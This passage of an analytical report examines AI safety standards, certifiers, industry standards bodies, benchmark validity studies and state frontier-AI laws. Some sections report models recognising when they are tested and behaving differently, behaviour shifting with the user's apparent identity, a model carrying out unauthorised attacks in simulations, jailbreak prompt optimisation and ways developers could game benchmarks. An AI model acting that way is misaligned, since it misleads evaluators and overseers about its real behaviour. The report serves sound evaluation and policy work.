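ISO/IEC 42006, which followed in July 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers. It adds to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems, which already bar a certifier from auditing a system it recently helped to design. Under the new standard, certifiers must have auditors who understand AI technology and its risks, and must allow enough time for each audit. This should exclude firms that know nothing about AI, but the standard doesn't require certifiers to measure how safe a model is. The company also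 still chooses and pays its certifier, as the factories did under Gujarat's old system.

Eswatini's standards authority launched an AI safety centre with AICE Africa in October 2026, and allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* reports that the partners plan to draw on ISO/IEC 42001. Any certification service will need qualified staff, accreditation and validated ways of assessing AI. ISO/IEC 42006, a rulebook for certifiers, helps with the first two but can't provide the third.

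### Repeated tests and insurance

AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision), relies more on technical tests. Its developer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is an American start-up that links certification to insurance and works with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A certificate lasts a year, but at least once every three months testers must try to make the agent fail, for example by tricking it into leaking data or taking an action its operator has forbidden. The company also revises the standard every quarter.

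The shorter interval matters because AI products change quickly. If a developer updates an agent every month, about a dozen versions come out between yearly audits, compared with about three between quarterly tests. The tests also produce evidence about the agent's behaviour, which a review of company procedures may not, though they can still miss a failure that nobody thought to look for.

Having an insurer issue the certificate could reduce the temptation to be lenient. Suppose the insurer covers losses of up to $10 million, and its lenient test misses a flaw that has a 5 percent chance of causing a loss that large. The flaw's expected cost to the insurer is $500,000, probably far more than it could earn from one certificate. An auditor that bears none of the loss doesn't have this incentive to be strict.

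But the insurer has reason to care only about losses it must pay. If a policy's limit is $10 million, a $10 million accident and a $10 billion disaster cost the insurer the same. Insurance is therefore better suited to improving tests for frequent, moderate failures than tests for the catastrophic risks that worry many frontier AI researchers.

### The Frontier Model Forum and Appia

AI developers have also set up their own organisations to agree on methods. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Its technical report *Frontier Capability Assessments* covers tests of whether a model could, for example, help someone develop a biological weapon or carry out an advanced cyberattack. The Forum describes the report as a snapshot of emerging practice across the industry and notes that the science is advancing rapidly.

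The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* describes the science of measuring AI safety as still relatively immature. The label "best practice" is therefore slightly awkward, because nobody can yet be sure that the most common methods are the best ones. A regulator who needs a method quickly may find few alternatives written by people who have run such tests, so these early practices could become a baseline simply because they are available.

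The Appia Foundation, which began in June 2026, aims to turn international standards into criteria that an assessor can check. The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit best known for supporting open-source software, hosts it. Appia's 13 initial members include the AI developers OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, manufacturers such as Siemens, Ericsson and Mitsubishi Electric, and the payments company Mastercard. Some members both buy and sell AI. Other members include Armilla AI, which insures AI risks, and Nemko, which sells testing and certification. The initial members did not include any consumer or worker organisations.

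Appia's specifications have two layers. One sets out requirements and guidance, and the other helps assessors check whether they have been followed. Both consist of modules, so that each company assesses only its own part. For example, a developer might show that its language model meets the relevant modules. A software company that uses the model to assess loan applications would pass on that evidence and add its own for the parts it built. A bank buying the product would receive both sets of evidence and have to check only how its staff use the product.

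Relying on the developer's evidence could save companies a lot of work, but it also means one mistake can spread. Suppose the developer's assessor misses a flaw, and 20 companies build products on the model. If all 20 rely on the developer's evidence, none of them will check for the flaw. If each company instead tested the model independently and had a 10 percent chance of noticing the flaw, the chance that at least one would notice it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent.

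Evidence also has to match the product. Arconic sold the Grenfell panels in Britain with a test result from an earlier product, and a similar error would be easy to make with AI. A bank that gives a model new instructions and access to customer accounts can learn little from a test of the same model with its safeguards on and no internet access. Appia's system would be safer if each piece of evidence specified the exact version and configuration, expired after significant changes, and came with a duty to warn everyone relying on it of any errors found.

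### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch their own standards body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to a report by The Information that Stan (2026) relays in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Most of the details come from unnamed people. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that OpenAI has confirmed it is working with the other two on the idea.

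The fullest account of The Information's report is a Chinese-language article by 李, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. According to 李, the Authority would write the criteria for which models need testing, support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. Its founders haven't decided whether it should test models itself or how to divide that work with the federal AI standards centre. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside its scope at first.

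The companies based the plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokerage firms. But FINRA works under a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which must approve most of its rules and can overturn its penalties. Most firms that sell securities to the public have to join, and FINRA can fine or expel them.

The AI version would have no government supervisor. The companies had wanted one, but a draft executive order on a public-private body stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new rules. According to 李, the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

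Stan notes that the Authority's enforcement powers remain unsettled. If no law backs the Authority, a company that disliked a ruling could presumably leave and keep selling its models. The American nuclear industry's safety body avoided this problem because a government regulator backed it. In July 2026, when federal backing still looked possible, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that a FINRA-style body's effectiveness would depend on how it was designed.

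The power to accredit auditors could give the Authority considerable influence even if it never fined anyone. The White House Accord that leading AI companies signed in September 2026 also provides for outside auditors, and companies may prefer auditors that the Authority has approved. An auditor that called the Authority's tests inadequate might then be criticising the organisation that decides whether the auditor can keep working.

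### The case for industry bodies, and the case against

A small group of companies can revise a method whenever its staff find a problem, though nothing guarantees that they will. This speed is the easiest advantage to demonstrate. The European system took three and a half years to produce one cited standard on company procedures, and a fixed test for frontier models could become obsolete in that time.

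Companies also have expertise and equipment that few others have. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed the FINRA model in July, argued that most of the funding would need to come from industry to attract talented staff and pay for large-scale testing. He is probably right about the cost, but the credit rating agencies also depended on the firms whose products they rated, so it matters whether a company can cut its contribution after a bad result. A compulsory levy distributed by a neutral body would be safer than voluntary payments.

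Shared standards can make companies' test results easier to compare, which matters because the way a test is run can change its result. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an evaluator should disclose about a test, including which system it examined, what tools the system could use, how hard the evaluator tried to draw out its abilities and what resources were available. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that raising a test's limit on computing power changes both a model's measured capability and how fast the most advanced models appear to be improving, according to a summary on AISI's blog. If one company tests with a low limit and another with a high one, the first company's model may look safer only because it was tested less.

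Shared rules would expose that difference, but they could also make every company use the low limit. Companies that write the rules together all benefit from tests their current products can pass, even though they compete in other ways.

They can also take part in far more forums than their critics can. OpenAI lists eight standards efforts it is involved in besides Appia, including the international committee on AI standards, the Frontier Model Forum and a consortium run by NIST, the US standards institute. A small company or a consumer organisation would struggle to send a qualified person to all nine. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Cohere competes with them, so he has a commercial interest, but he raises a fair question about who gets to take part.

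Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US agency that enforces competition law, gave a similar warning in September 2026. He said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an exemption from antitrust law. He thought they were asking for barriers against new competitors. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that he called this his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a narrow waiver a few days earlier.

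The antitrust exemption and the Standards Authority are separate proposals. Amodei wanted rivals to be able to coordinate a slowdown in development, which comes close to an agreement to limit output. Discussing how to test a model is much less likely to break antitrust law, and OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the companies needed no waiver to discuss safety. Several antitrust experts said that American authorities already allow companies to share information about cybersecurity. By October the Trump administration was calling the exemption bid "moat-digging", according to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

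Ferguson's concern about standards has a good precedent. In 1980 the association that publishes America's National Electrical Code considered approving plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipes and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that this campaign was not immune from antitrust law, so a rival that had lost sales could sue. People left unprotected by a weak safety test can't easily use the same law, because it protects competition and doesn't require standards to be strict enough.

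Many governments want more than industry standards. The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust* reports that in September 2026 Singapore joined more than 20 countries and the EU in calling for binding international oversight of frontier models to replace corporate self-regulation. Meanwhile, companies continue to sign voluntary texts. On 4 December, executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies attended the launch of the Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles III had promoted. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) says the principles are not meant to shape future regulation.

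### Standards work at public institutes

NIST and AISI are government bodies, so they don't depend on selling certificates or models. NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework divides managing AI risks into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The framework is voluntary and lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept, much as ISO/IEC 42001 does. Voluntary guidance can still acquire legal force, as in Texas, where a company has a defence if it finds a violation through its own review while substantially following NIST's guidance on generative AI.

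NIST also houses the federal centre for AI standards and testing, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and previously the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that a recent executive order directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications.

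On 16 October 2026, CAISSI and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train or test AI agents. The practices include using outside auditors, limiting what an agent can reach, and starting a training run only when leadership is satisfied with the safeguards. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that actions resulting from an attacker's hidden instructions count as "instructed".

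A shared definition would make incident counts from different companies easier to compare, and it would also affect how safe the companies look. If an attacker's message tricked an agent into sending money to a stranger, the company could leave that out of its control incidents, although it should still count it as a security failure. A buyer who saw only the number of control incidents would overestimate the company's safety.

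Companies contribute to this work too, through a task group in NIST's consortium whose members gave feedback on the ten practices. NIST still has the final say over its own text, an important difference from the planned Standards Authority. In July, NIST also launched a programme that evaluates models on secret data, so developers can't train on the answers. Appia's public specifications are easier for outsiders to criticise. A good standard could combine these approaches by publishing the method and keeping the test questions private.

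In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026), AISI says it will draw on three years of testing frontier models to work with developers and others on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. It concentrates on the controls it considers most urgent, partly because risks now appear while companies are still developing a model. AISI says it isn't seeking to impose requirements. Britain and Canada have also agreed to work on compatible AI security standards, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*.

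AISI could bring test results into a standards committee that might otherwise hear mainly from companies. But it has no legal power to demand access to models and relies on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In September, Anthropic chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before release, which Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) calls a first for a major model. Relying on goodwill might make AISI hesitate to recommend practices that companies would resent. Still, later in September it published an embarrassing finding for OpenAI, that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

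## Studies of whether AI safety benchmarks measure safety

A standards committee that wants to quantify AI safety will probably use an existing benchmark, because designing a new one is slow and expensive. The standard then inherits the benchmark's faults. The most serious would be low construct validity, which means that the test doesn't measure what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks for language models (the systems behind chatbots), uses intelligence as its example. A model that does well on an intelligence test with high construct validity is in some sense intelligent, but if the test's validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading.

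### Safety scores that rise with general ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether a higher score on a safety benchmark meant that a model was safer or only more capable. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled the scores on each test to the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for 71 percent of the variation between models, so they used it as a capability score. Mixtral 8x22B, a large model, scored 4.85, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

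They then ranked the models on each safety benchmark, with the safest first, and compared that ranking with the capability ranking. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they are unrelated. The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, so a safety benchmark with a similar figure is hard to distinguish from another capability test.

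| What counts as safe | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people tend to prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Avoiding stereotypes when the text contains the answer | BBQ Disambiguated | 0.77 |
| Avoiding stereotypes when the text doesn't contain the answer | BBQ Ambiguous | −0.37 |
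| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Not just repeating the answer the user prefers | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge that could help with biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks in their study closely tracked capability. A company could train a bigger model, report a higher TruthfulQA score and present it as progress on safety, even if nobody there had worked on safety. They call this safetywashing, though it doesn't require bad faith. In BBQ, the disambiguated version is meant as a comparison for the ambiguous one, but according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind has reported the disambiguated score as a safety result.

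Sometimes a safety benchmark's scoring formula also rewards accuracy. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, adds a penalty for poor calibration to a penalty for uncertainty. A model that is 60 percent confident in every answer and right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A model that is 99 percent confident in every answer and right 90 percent of the time is overconfident, but it gets a better score of 0.09² + 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.10, because it is right more often. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.955 between accuracy and good Brier scores, but only 0.20 when they left out the uncertainty penalty.

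If a law or a contract set a minimum score on a benchmark like TruthfulQA, the requirement would become easier to meet with each generation of models. Within a few years, nearly every new model might pass without its developer doing anything differently.

However, a high correlation is not always a defect. A patient who asks a chatbot about a drug benefits from an accurate answer whether the accuracy came from safety research or from a bigger model. The correlation weakens a company's claim to have made a special effort on safety more than a claim about how the model behaves. Ren and colleagues accept that a correlated benchmark may capture something real, and conclude that in that case safety researchers should work on problems that bigger models won't solve. They also warn that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. A test that assigned scores at random would have a correlation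 near zero.

These correlations are fairly rough estimates. Ren and colleagues count a correlation below 0.4 as low, but with only 26 models, a measured value of 0.4 is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.7. Their models also differed enormously in ability, which makes ability more likely to dominate a ranking. Among a few frontier models of similar ability, the same benchmark might measure something else.

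Later researchers have refined the method. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a study of economic benchmarks, replaces principal component analysis with factor analysis, which separates what several tests have in common from what is specific to each. It also adjusts for release date, because two scores can both rise from year to year without measuring the same thing. However, this adjustment also removes some genuine improvement, since newer models are better.

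Scores on safety tests don't always correlate strongly with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to take harmful actions when they have the means, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a widely used ranking of general quality.

### Safety tests that disagree with each other

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares model rankings on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks that claimed to measure the same capability mostly ranked models in a similar order, but benchmarks that claimed to measure the same safety property did not. The researchers say many safety concepts may have several distinct parts, so they don't take the disagreement as proof that the safety tests are badly made.

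*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that a single underlying "safety" trait explained only 47 percent of the variation, while three traits explained 77 percent. One of the three was strictness in refusing requests. Models that did well on HarmBench, which rewards refusing harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which penalises refusing acceptable ones. A developer could therefore improve its HarmBench score by making its model refuse more requests of all kinds. A second trait, which linked the TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer benchmarks, was almost unrelated to strictness.

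Benchmarks for AI agents have similar problems. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examines four of them, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one, R-Judge, a model must decide whether an agent behaved unsafely. The main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe cases the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five could distinguish safe from unsafe cases to some extent. That score implies that about 53 percent of the cases are unsafe, so about 47 percent of the program's warnings would be false.

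The same study shows that a small sample can mislead. With seven models, scores on R-Judge and another benchmark, AgentHarm, had a correlation of −0.64, which would suggest a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. AgentHarm agreed fairly well with a separate jailbreak test (0.72, with 19 models), but both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so their agreement is weak evidence about safety in general.

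*DeepSight* (2026) tested 14 models for severe risks. No model came first on more than two of the benchmarks, and eight models came first on at least one. When benchmarks disagree like this, a company can announce its most flattering result and leave out the rest, much as it can look for a lenient auditor.

### What benchmark designers leave out

Comparing scores can show that two tests disagree, but researchers have to examine how each benchmark works to find out why. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) did this for 210 safety benchmarks, which they classified by hand. They say the exact counts are only indicative.

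| Feature | Benchmarks (of 210) |
| --- | --- |
| Test only for known risks, with predetermined triggers | 170 |
| Rely mainly or only on a pass-or-fail rate | 166 |
| Use single exchanges instead of longer conversations | 143 |
| State which risks they don't cover | 72 |
| Distinguish between more and less severe harm | 36 |
| Give a principled reason for their severity levels | 14 |

A pass rate treats every failure as equally bad and every kind of request as equally common. Yu and colleagues show how much the second assumption matters by multiplying how often harmful requests occur in real conversations by the share of them that a model answers. They use Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, as their example.

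| Category | Refusal rate on the benchmark | Requests per million | Requests answered per million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 1,400 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 7,900 | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 59,300 | 9,010 |

(Yu and colleagues print different results for violence and sexual content, but their formula and inputs give these figures.) The model would answer about 800 times as many sexual requests as self-harm requests, even though its refusal rates all look respectable. This assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's, which may not be true. The counts also don't measure severity, and 11 bad answers about self-harm could easily do more damage than 9,000 answers about sex.

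The harm a chatbot can do also depends on how many people use it. Yu and colleagues built their own small benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers in mental-health crises. In scenarios about a suicide attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses 12.5 percent of the time. But they estimated that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times as high, largely because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The factor of 14 is only approximate because it depends on rough assumptions about usage.

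Results from different benchmarks are also harder to compare than their labels suggest. *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, the catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks, lists three that report a "safety score". One score measures whether a model withheld forbidden information, another measures safety for a particular user, and the third is a weighted measure of medical safety. A score of 90 percent would therefore mean something different on each. The catalogue also includes NESSiE, a better-designed benchmark that gives credit only if a model both withholds information from people who shouldn't have it and provides it to people who should.

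Of the catalogue's 195 benchmarks, 165 are in English only, so a model could pass all of those and still behave badly in Hindi.

### AILuminate's relative grades

MLCommons, a nonprofit best known for benchmarks of computing speed, wants companies across the industry to use its safety benchmark, AILuminate. At the benchmark's launch, executive director Rebecca Weiss said MLCommons was equipped to "advance a global baseline on AI risk and reliability", according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024).

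*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) explains how the MLCommons benchmark works. MLCommons sends a system 12,000 hidden prompts, 1,000 in each of 12 categories such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. Half imitate a user who asks bluntly for something harmful, and half imitate one who knows a few tricks for getting around safeguards. Developers can practise on a separate set of 12,000. A group of language models judges whether each answer breaks the benchmark's rules. MLCommons doesn't reveal which models it uses, because a developer could otherwise build them into its product as a filter and get a perfect score without the product being perfectly safe.

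Hiding the prompts makes it harder, but not impossible, to train a model on the test, since a developer that runs its model on its own servers receives the prompts whenever someone tests it there. Ghosh and colleagues list this among the ways the benchmark could fail.

Companies play a large part in the project but do not control it outright. The MLCommons board balances universities, small companies and large ones. The working group that designed AILuminate was open to everyone, although most participants were researchers and engineers, and it made decisions by consensus. Its three chairs came from Google, Stanford University and Eindhoven University of Technology. Companies that sponsored the work could have their systems included in the first results. Ghosh and colleagues list the lack of a public comment period among the benchmark's limitations. European harmonised standards, by comparison,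 go through a public enquiry.

AILuminate's grades depend mostly on how a system compares with a reference score. MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models among those that are relatively open and have under 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse of their two scores as the reference. The last column applies this to a model that gives unsafe answers to 3 percent of prompts.

| Grade | Rate of unsafe answers | Reference rate at which a 3 percent model gets this grade |
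| --- | --- | --- |
| Excellent | 0.1 percent or less, whatever the reference | None |
| Very Good | At most 0.5 times the reference | 6 percent or more |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times | Between 2 and 6 percent |
| Fair | At least 1.5 but less than 3 times | More than 1 and up to 2 percent |
| Poor | At least 3 times | 1 percent or less |

With a reference of 2 percent, the model is at exactly 1.5 times the reference and gets a Fair. With a reference of 4 percent, it is at 0.75 times and gets a Good, although its answers are the same. (The MLCommons website describes Fair as "more than 1.5x" the reference, so on that wording a model at exactly 1.5 would still be Good.)

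Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time, which would make the grades stricter. The rule for choosing the reference also gives some protection against it getting worse. If the prompts and graders stay the same and older models remain eligible, adding new models can lower the second-best score but can't raise it. The reference could still get worse if one of the best small models dropped out. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* names three systems, from xAI, Tencent and Nvidia, whose makers had prohibited testing or asked to have the results left out. None of the three appears to have been small and open enough to serve as a reference, but the maker of an eligible model could presumably do the same.

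The published grades also set no fixed upper limit on the share of unsafe answers a system can give and still earn a Good. If the two best small open models gave unsafe answers to 10 percent of prompts, a system with 14 percent would still qualify. A hospital that required a Good from its suppliers would be requiring a system about as safe as those models, which might not be safe enough for patients.

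The designers had sensible reasons for grading this way. A fixed threshold strict enough to be meaningful might have failed every system on the market, while a comparison with widely available models shows what is achievable now. The Excellent grade is fixed, and no system they had tested had reached it at launch, which gave developers a goal. A relative grade should also reduce the effect of mistakes by the automated graders, because they make the same kind of mistakes when scoring the reference.

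That last argument is only partly right. The graders err on the side of caution, so they mark some safe answers as unsafe. Suppose they do this to 2 percent of safe answers and never miss an unsafe one. If 2 percent of the reference's answers are unsafe, its measured rate is 3.96 percent. A model with half the reference's true rate should get a Very Good, but its measured rate is 2.98 percent, or 0.75 times the reference's, so it gets a Good. A model with three times the reference's true rate should get a Poor, but its measured rate is only 1.99 times the reference's, so it gets a Fair. False alarms push every grade towards the middle, making the worst systems look safer than they are and the best look less safe. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the margin of error for a single result can span several grades.

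The test also leaves out expert users who adapt their prompts to a particular model. Ghosh and colleagues say such users would get unsafe answers at a substantially higher rate. In an exploratory study for the project, the company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its prompts from 8 to 78 percent in fewer than five rounds of automatic improvement. When MLCommons later tested 39 models with jailbreaks, none did as well as it had on the ordinary safety test.

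MLCommons acknowledges much of this. Its results page says that a good grade doesn't mean a model is safe, only that the test found no critical weakness, and MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* tells users not to rely on the benchmark alone. But a busy purchasing manager is more likely to remember the grade than these warnings, and Ghosh and colleagues say the single overall grade is meant to help non-technical people answer questions such as "Should I buy this system?"

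MLCommons has also been preparing its tests for use in formal reviews. Early in 2026, it criticised existing ways of classifying jailbreaks because organisations that use them struggle to justify their coverage to auditors and regulators (MLCommons, 2026). It designed its draft jailbreak benchmark to supply evidence for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. A certifier could then check that a company had run the benchmark and recorded the result, but the company would still decide what result was good enough.

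### Reviewing the reviewers' tools

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) describes BenchRisk, a project that treats benchmarks as products that can fail. BenchRisk lists the ways a benchmark could lead someone to a false conclusion about a model, scores each by severity, and credits measures that make these failures less likely or less harmful. This is close to a review of whether the test is adequate, which a standards body could ask for before adopting a benchmark.

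Ghosh and colleagues published an early version of such a checklist for AILuminate. One possible failure they identify is that the prompts don't reflect how people use chatbots. They list three remedies, including collecting prompts from systems in real use, and report that AILuminate had adopted none of them.

BenchRisk assumes that organisations describe their benchmarks honestly, so it can't catch those that don't. Its reviewers also aren't complete outsiders, because the project grew out of work on an earlier version of the MLCommons benchmark. MLCommons says members of its working group helped develop a "benchmark of benchmark reliability" with researchers at UL Research Institutes, which is part of the family of organisations behind the hair-dryer standard. People who build a benchmark know best where it might fail, but they may be slower to conclude that it should be scrapped.

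### When a benchmark should be retired

Even a good benchmark can stop measuring what it was designed to measure as models improve. Ren and colleagues give the example of ANLI, a set of language puzzles chosen because the best models of the time got them wrong. It may once have measured how easily a model could be fooled, but by 2024 its scores had a correlation of 0.82 with general capability. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the same problem for AI tests generally, with progress outpacing the evaluations meant to measure it.

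Many safety benchmarks are not maintained. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* classes the code repositories of 137 of its 195 benchmarks as stale. Some old tests are finished and need no changes, so a stale repository doesn't prove that a benchmark is useless. A benchmark can also become popular with little scrutiny. AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, has more than 2,600 citations, although its paper was never peer reviewed.

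AILuminate has a clearer procedure. A company that publishes a result must give the benchmark's version number. Once MLCommons replaces that version, the company must label the result "obsolete" and say that nobody should use it for safety decisions. MLCommons also keeps spare prompts to swap into the hidden set. It can publicly correct companies that break its rules, restrict their use of its trademarks or permanently ban them from the benchmark.

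MLCommons has these powers, which people who release a public dataset lack, because it owns the name and the hidden prompts. An outsider who wants an AILuminate test withdrawn therefore has to persuade MLCommons. Getting a test withdrawn would be even harder if a law or contract had cited the old version, as the American hair-dryer rule did with an edition of UL 859.

### Models that respond to who is asking

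All these studies assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes research that casts doubt on this. Researchers from Apollo Research and the MATS training programme used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets to show that leading models are good at recognising when they are being tested.

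The apparent identity of the user can also matter. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested Claude models with 280 user identities in *User awareness in frontier models*, a 2026 study published by the research organisation Transluce. The identities were 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 ordinary Americans. The model saw the user's email address and a short note with their name and background. It then did tasks unrelated to the user's identity, such as predicting its own behaviour in a dilemma, estimating whether it could solve a hard problem, grading an answer and responding to a borderline harmful request.

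On average, the differences were small. With well-known people in AI, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve the problem, and it graded 0.11 points more harshly on a 10-point scale. It refused outright about as often.

The differences were much larger for some individuals. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads work on Claude's character at Anthropic, the model's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. When the user appeared to be the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of AI companies, it was 14 points more likely to treat them as suspicious and 13 points less likely to give substantive help. These are among the most extreme results from a large group, so chance has probably exaggerated them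 somewhat.

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though. Zhong and colleagues repeated two of the tasks on 24 models from several companies, and Askell's name lowered the model's confidence in its own behaviour in 22 of them. The drop was statistically significant in 16, and no model showed a significant increase. When they tested all 280 users on GLM-5.2, a model from another developer, AI safety researchers again dominated the top of the list, but they were different people, and Askell ranked 45th.

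Testers can't rely on a model's reasoning to show whether the user's identity changed its behaviour. The older GLM-4.6 mentioned the user's identity in 64 percent of its reasoning traces, but the latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3 percent, though some still changed their behaviour. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63 percent.

Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful in the situations they tested, and a model's stated confidence can change without changing what it would do. The practical concern is that many safety tests use made-up names and companies, while the people who run them often work for organisations a model could recognise. An outside evaluator could check for this by running a sample of its tests twice, once from its own accounts and once from accounts that look like ordinary customers'.

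## How company safety frameworks entered laws and accords

AI companies use frontier safety frameworks to decide how to respond to a test result, such as by strengthening safeguards or delaying a release. Anthropic published the first of these, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Less than three years later, Illinois passed a law that makes large developers write a similar document and hire an outside auditor every year. State laws like this one kept most of the structure of Anthropic's policy but left out its promise to pause.

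### From one company's policy to state law

Anthropic borrowed the idea of biosafety levels, under which laboratories take stricter precautions with more dangerous germs. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels by the harm they could enable, and promised to test for dangerous capabilities as its models grew. It also promised to pause if a model was about to reach a level for which it had no adequate safeguards. ARC Evals, an outside evaluator now called METR, had a good deal of influence on the approach from the start.

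In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish their own safety frameworks. Each company would define the point at which a severe risk became intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that point. The companies also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it. A company could meet this last commitment by saying that no outsiders were involved.

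The EU built company safety frameworks into its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers of the most capable models have binding duties under the AI Act, and following the Code is the simplest way for them to show compliance. A signatory writes a "Safety and Security Framework", sets its own risk tiers and goes ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

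California's SB 53 followed in September 2025. New York then amended its RAISE Act to resemble it, and Illinois passed SB 315 in May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three as sharing a "core regulatory template", and DLA Piper (2026) finds their scope and substance very similar except for the Illinois audits. SB 315, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing its approach to ten topics. The list matches California's almost word for word. The act applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

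The ten topics include how the developer defines the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" when deciding whether to deploy. But the Act doesn't set the thresholds or forbid a company to release a model that crosses one. A company must comply with its own framework, so if the framework contains a promise to stop, that promise is binding. The company can still change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

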